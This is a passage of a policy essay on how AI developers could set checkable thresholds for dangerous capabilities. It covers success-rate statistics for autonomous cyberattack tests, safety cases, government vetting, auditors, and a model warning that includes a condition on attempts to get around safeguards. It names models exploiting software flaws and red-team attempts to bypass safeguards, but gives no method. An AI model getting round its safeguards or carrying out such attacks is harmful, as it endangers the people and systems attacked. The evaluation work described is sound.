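The rule amounts to "at least one success", because any success raises the lower end above zero. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.0025. A model that could never complete the attack would never succeed, so one success is enough to rule out a rate of exactly zero. The rule therefore does not keep the result from depending on "a single noisy draw", as Anterola and colleagues intend.

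A model's chance of crossing such a threshold depends heavily on how many times somebody tests it. If its true success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True success rate | Chance of crossing in 10 attempts | Chance of crossing in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% |

Two companies with identical models could therefore have different duties because one ran more attempts. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a reason to run as few as possible. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers fix the number of attempts before testing, so that a company can't stop when it suits them. Every company would also have to use the same number for the results to be comparable.

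Ten attempts are too few to give much reassurance, because a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of about 30%.

A better rule might require the lower end of the interval to exceed a number such as 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten attempts, or eight in 60. Using more attempts would catch more of the capable models without catching many more weak ones. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold only about 1% of the time in either case, while a model with a true rate of 20% would cross it 32% of the time with ten attempts and 93% of the time with 60.

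The disadvantage is that somebody would have to defend choosing 5%. Anterola and colleagues considered and rejected a cutoff like this because people can argue about any particular number but will find it harder to dispute the difference between none and some.

The threshold also needs a fixed computing budget. Models do better when they can process more text during an attempt, and raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues set the limit at 100 million, though a model that fails within it might succeed for an attacker who can pay for more. They would also hold constant the software that connects the model to its tools, since better software can raise the score.

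Even with all of this settled, the lowest threshold will become less useful as more models cross it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed it in spring 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher levels for finding flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they have not specified a complete test for breaking into such targets.

They also propose a numerical threshold for AI research, which a company would cross if its models improved at five times the normal rate for at least three months. That would add (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of normal progress, as much as doubling the rate for a year. Anterola and colleagues calculated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved at about 2.7 times the normal rate between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, well below the threshold. Outsiders could repeat this calculation, whereas they could not check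 the redacted evidence behind Anthropic's own threshold. But they could not tell from the scores whether AI caused the improvement.

### Safety cases, government vetting and private auditors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Companies in aviation and energy have long had to make one before putting a system into service. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants safety cases for models as capable as Mythos. Each would contain a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and doubts that remain.

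For example, a developer might claim that giving its model to 50 vetted companies will not help ransomware gangs. Its evidence could include tests of its identity checks, and it might assume that no gang controls any of the companies. A reviewer could attack the weakest part of the argument. This approach suits models that change every few months, because the developer can choose new evidence for each one without waiting for lawmakers to update a test.

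The reviewer still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI than for a reactor or an aircraft, because engineers can list most of the ways those machines might fail and estimate the chance of each, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

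Sexton proposes mandatory vetting, in which a developer could not release a frontier model that failed a review. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could carry out the reviews, but Sexton thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. A government reviewer could use classified information more easily than a private one, but it might take years, as the Food and Drug Administration sometimes does. A future White House could also use the vetting power for reasons other than safety. Sexton would limit these risks by making decisions temporary, reversible and as transparent as is practical.

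Mandatory vetting would settle who decides whether a model is safe to release and when they decide it. But Sexton does not propose a level of danger at which they should block release, so the standard would remain as vague as before.

Private auditors are the main alternative. Sexton, citing an article by the policy analyst Dean Ball, gives the argument that private firms working for the developers could provide oversight without the United States losing its lead in AI. They might also be harder for a president to influence. But auditors that depend on developers to pay them may approve whatever the developers submit.

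Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. Public hazard levels like those proposed in November would give auditors, including the ones Illinois will require from 2028, a firmer standard than each company's own thresholds.

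The most promising arrangement uses an exact threshold to start a review and a broadly worded standard to decide its outcome. A model wrongly flagged by the threshold would then face a review rather than an automatic ban, so it would matter less if the test were crude. The reviewer could consider dangers that the test missed, and publishing the reasons for each decision would make later ones easier to predict.

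### What a checkable warning would contain

A developer can make its own warnings more useful without waiting for any of this. A release warning should state at least the capability that worries the developer, the test that revealed it, the result, how a comparison model did on the same test, and what would end the restriction. The table compares the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview with an invented one.

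| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A checkable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Producing deceptive or abusive text at scale | Finding and exploiting software flaws without help | Attacking a company network without help |
| Test | None for misuse | Several, including exploits for Firefox | A named 32-step attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Result | None for misuse | 181 working exploits for Firefox | 12 completions in 20 attempts |
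| Comparison model | None | Claude Opus 4.6, with two exploits | The developer's best public model, with none in 20 |
| Condition for lifting the restriction | None | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Safeguards that fail in fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them |

Anthropic's warning was nearly testable, but it lacked a measurable condition for lifting the restriction. Commerce and Anthropic later disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. A numerical condition would have given both sides a result to argue about, though it would not have prevented every disagreement.

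Testers could check the 1% condition in the last column. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 attempts. If none got through, that would be good evidence that the rate was below 1%, provided the attempts resembled what skilled attackers would try. A single method that works every time can matter more than the average rate, so the developer should also say what it would do if someone found one.

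The warning should also say that the restriction ends if a rival publishes a model with similar results. Withholding the first model would then protect very little, as OpenAI found when other developers released larger models than GPT-2. A review date would help too, because tests and defences both change within months.

None of this requires a developer to publish an exploit or the contents of a test. An outside tester could confirm the figures privately. A developer that finds a danger it cannot yet measure should still be free to warn people, but it could say that no test exists and give a date by which it will propose one.
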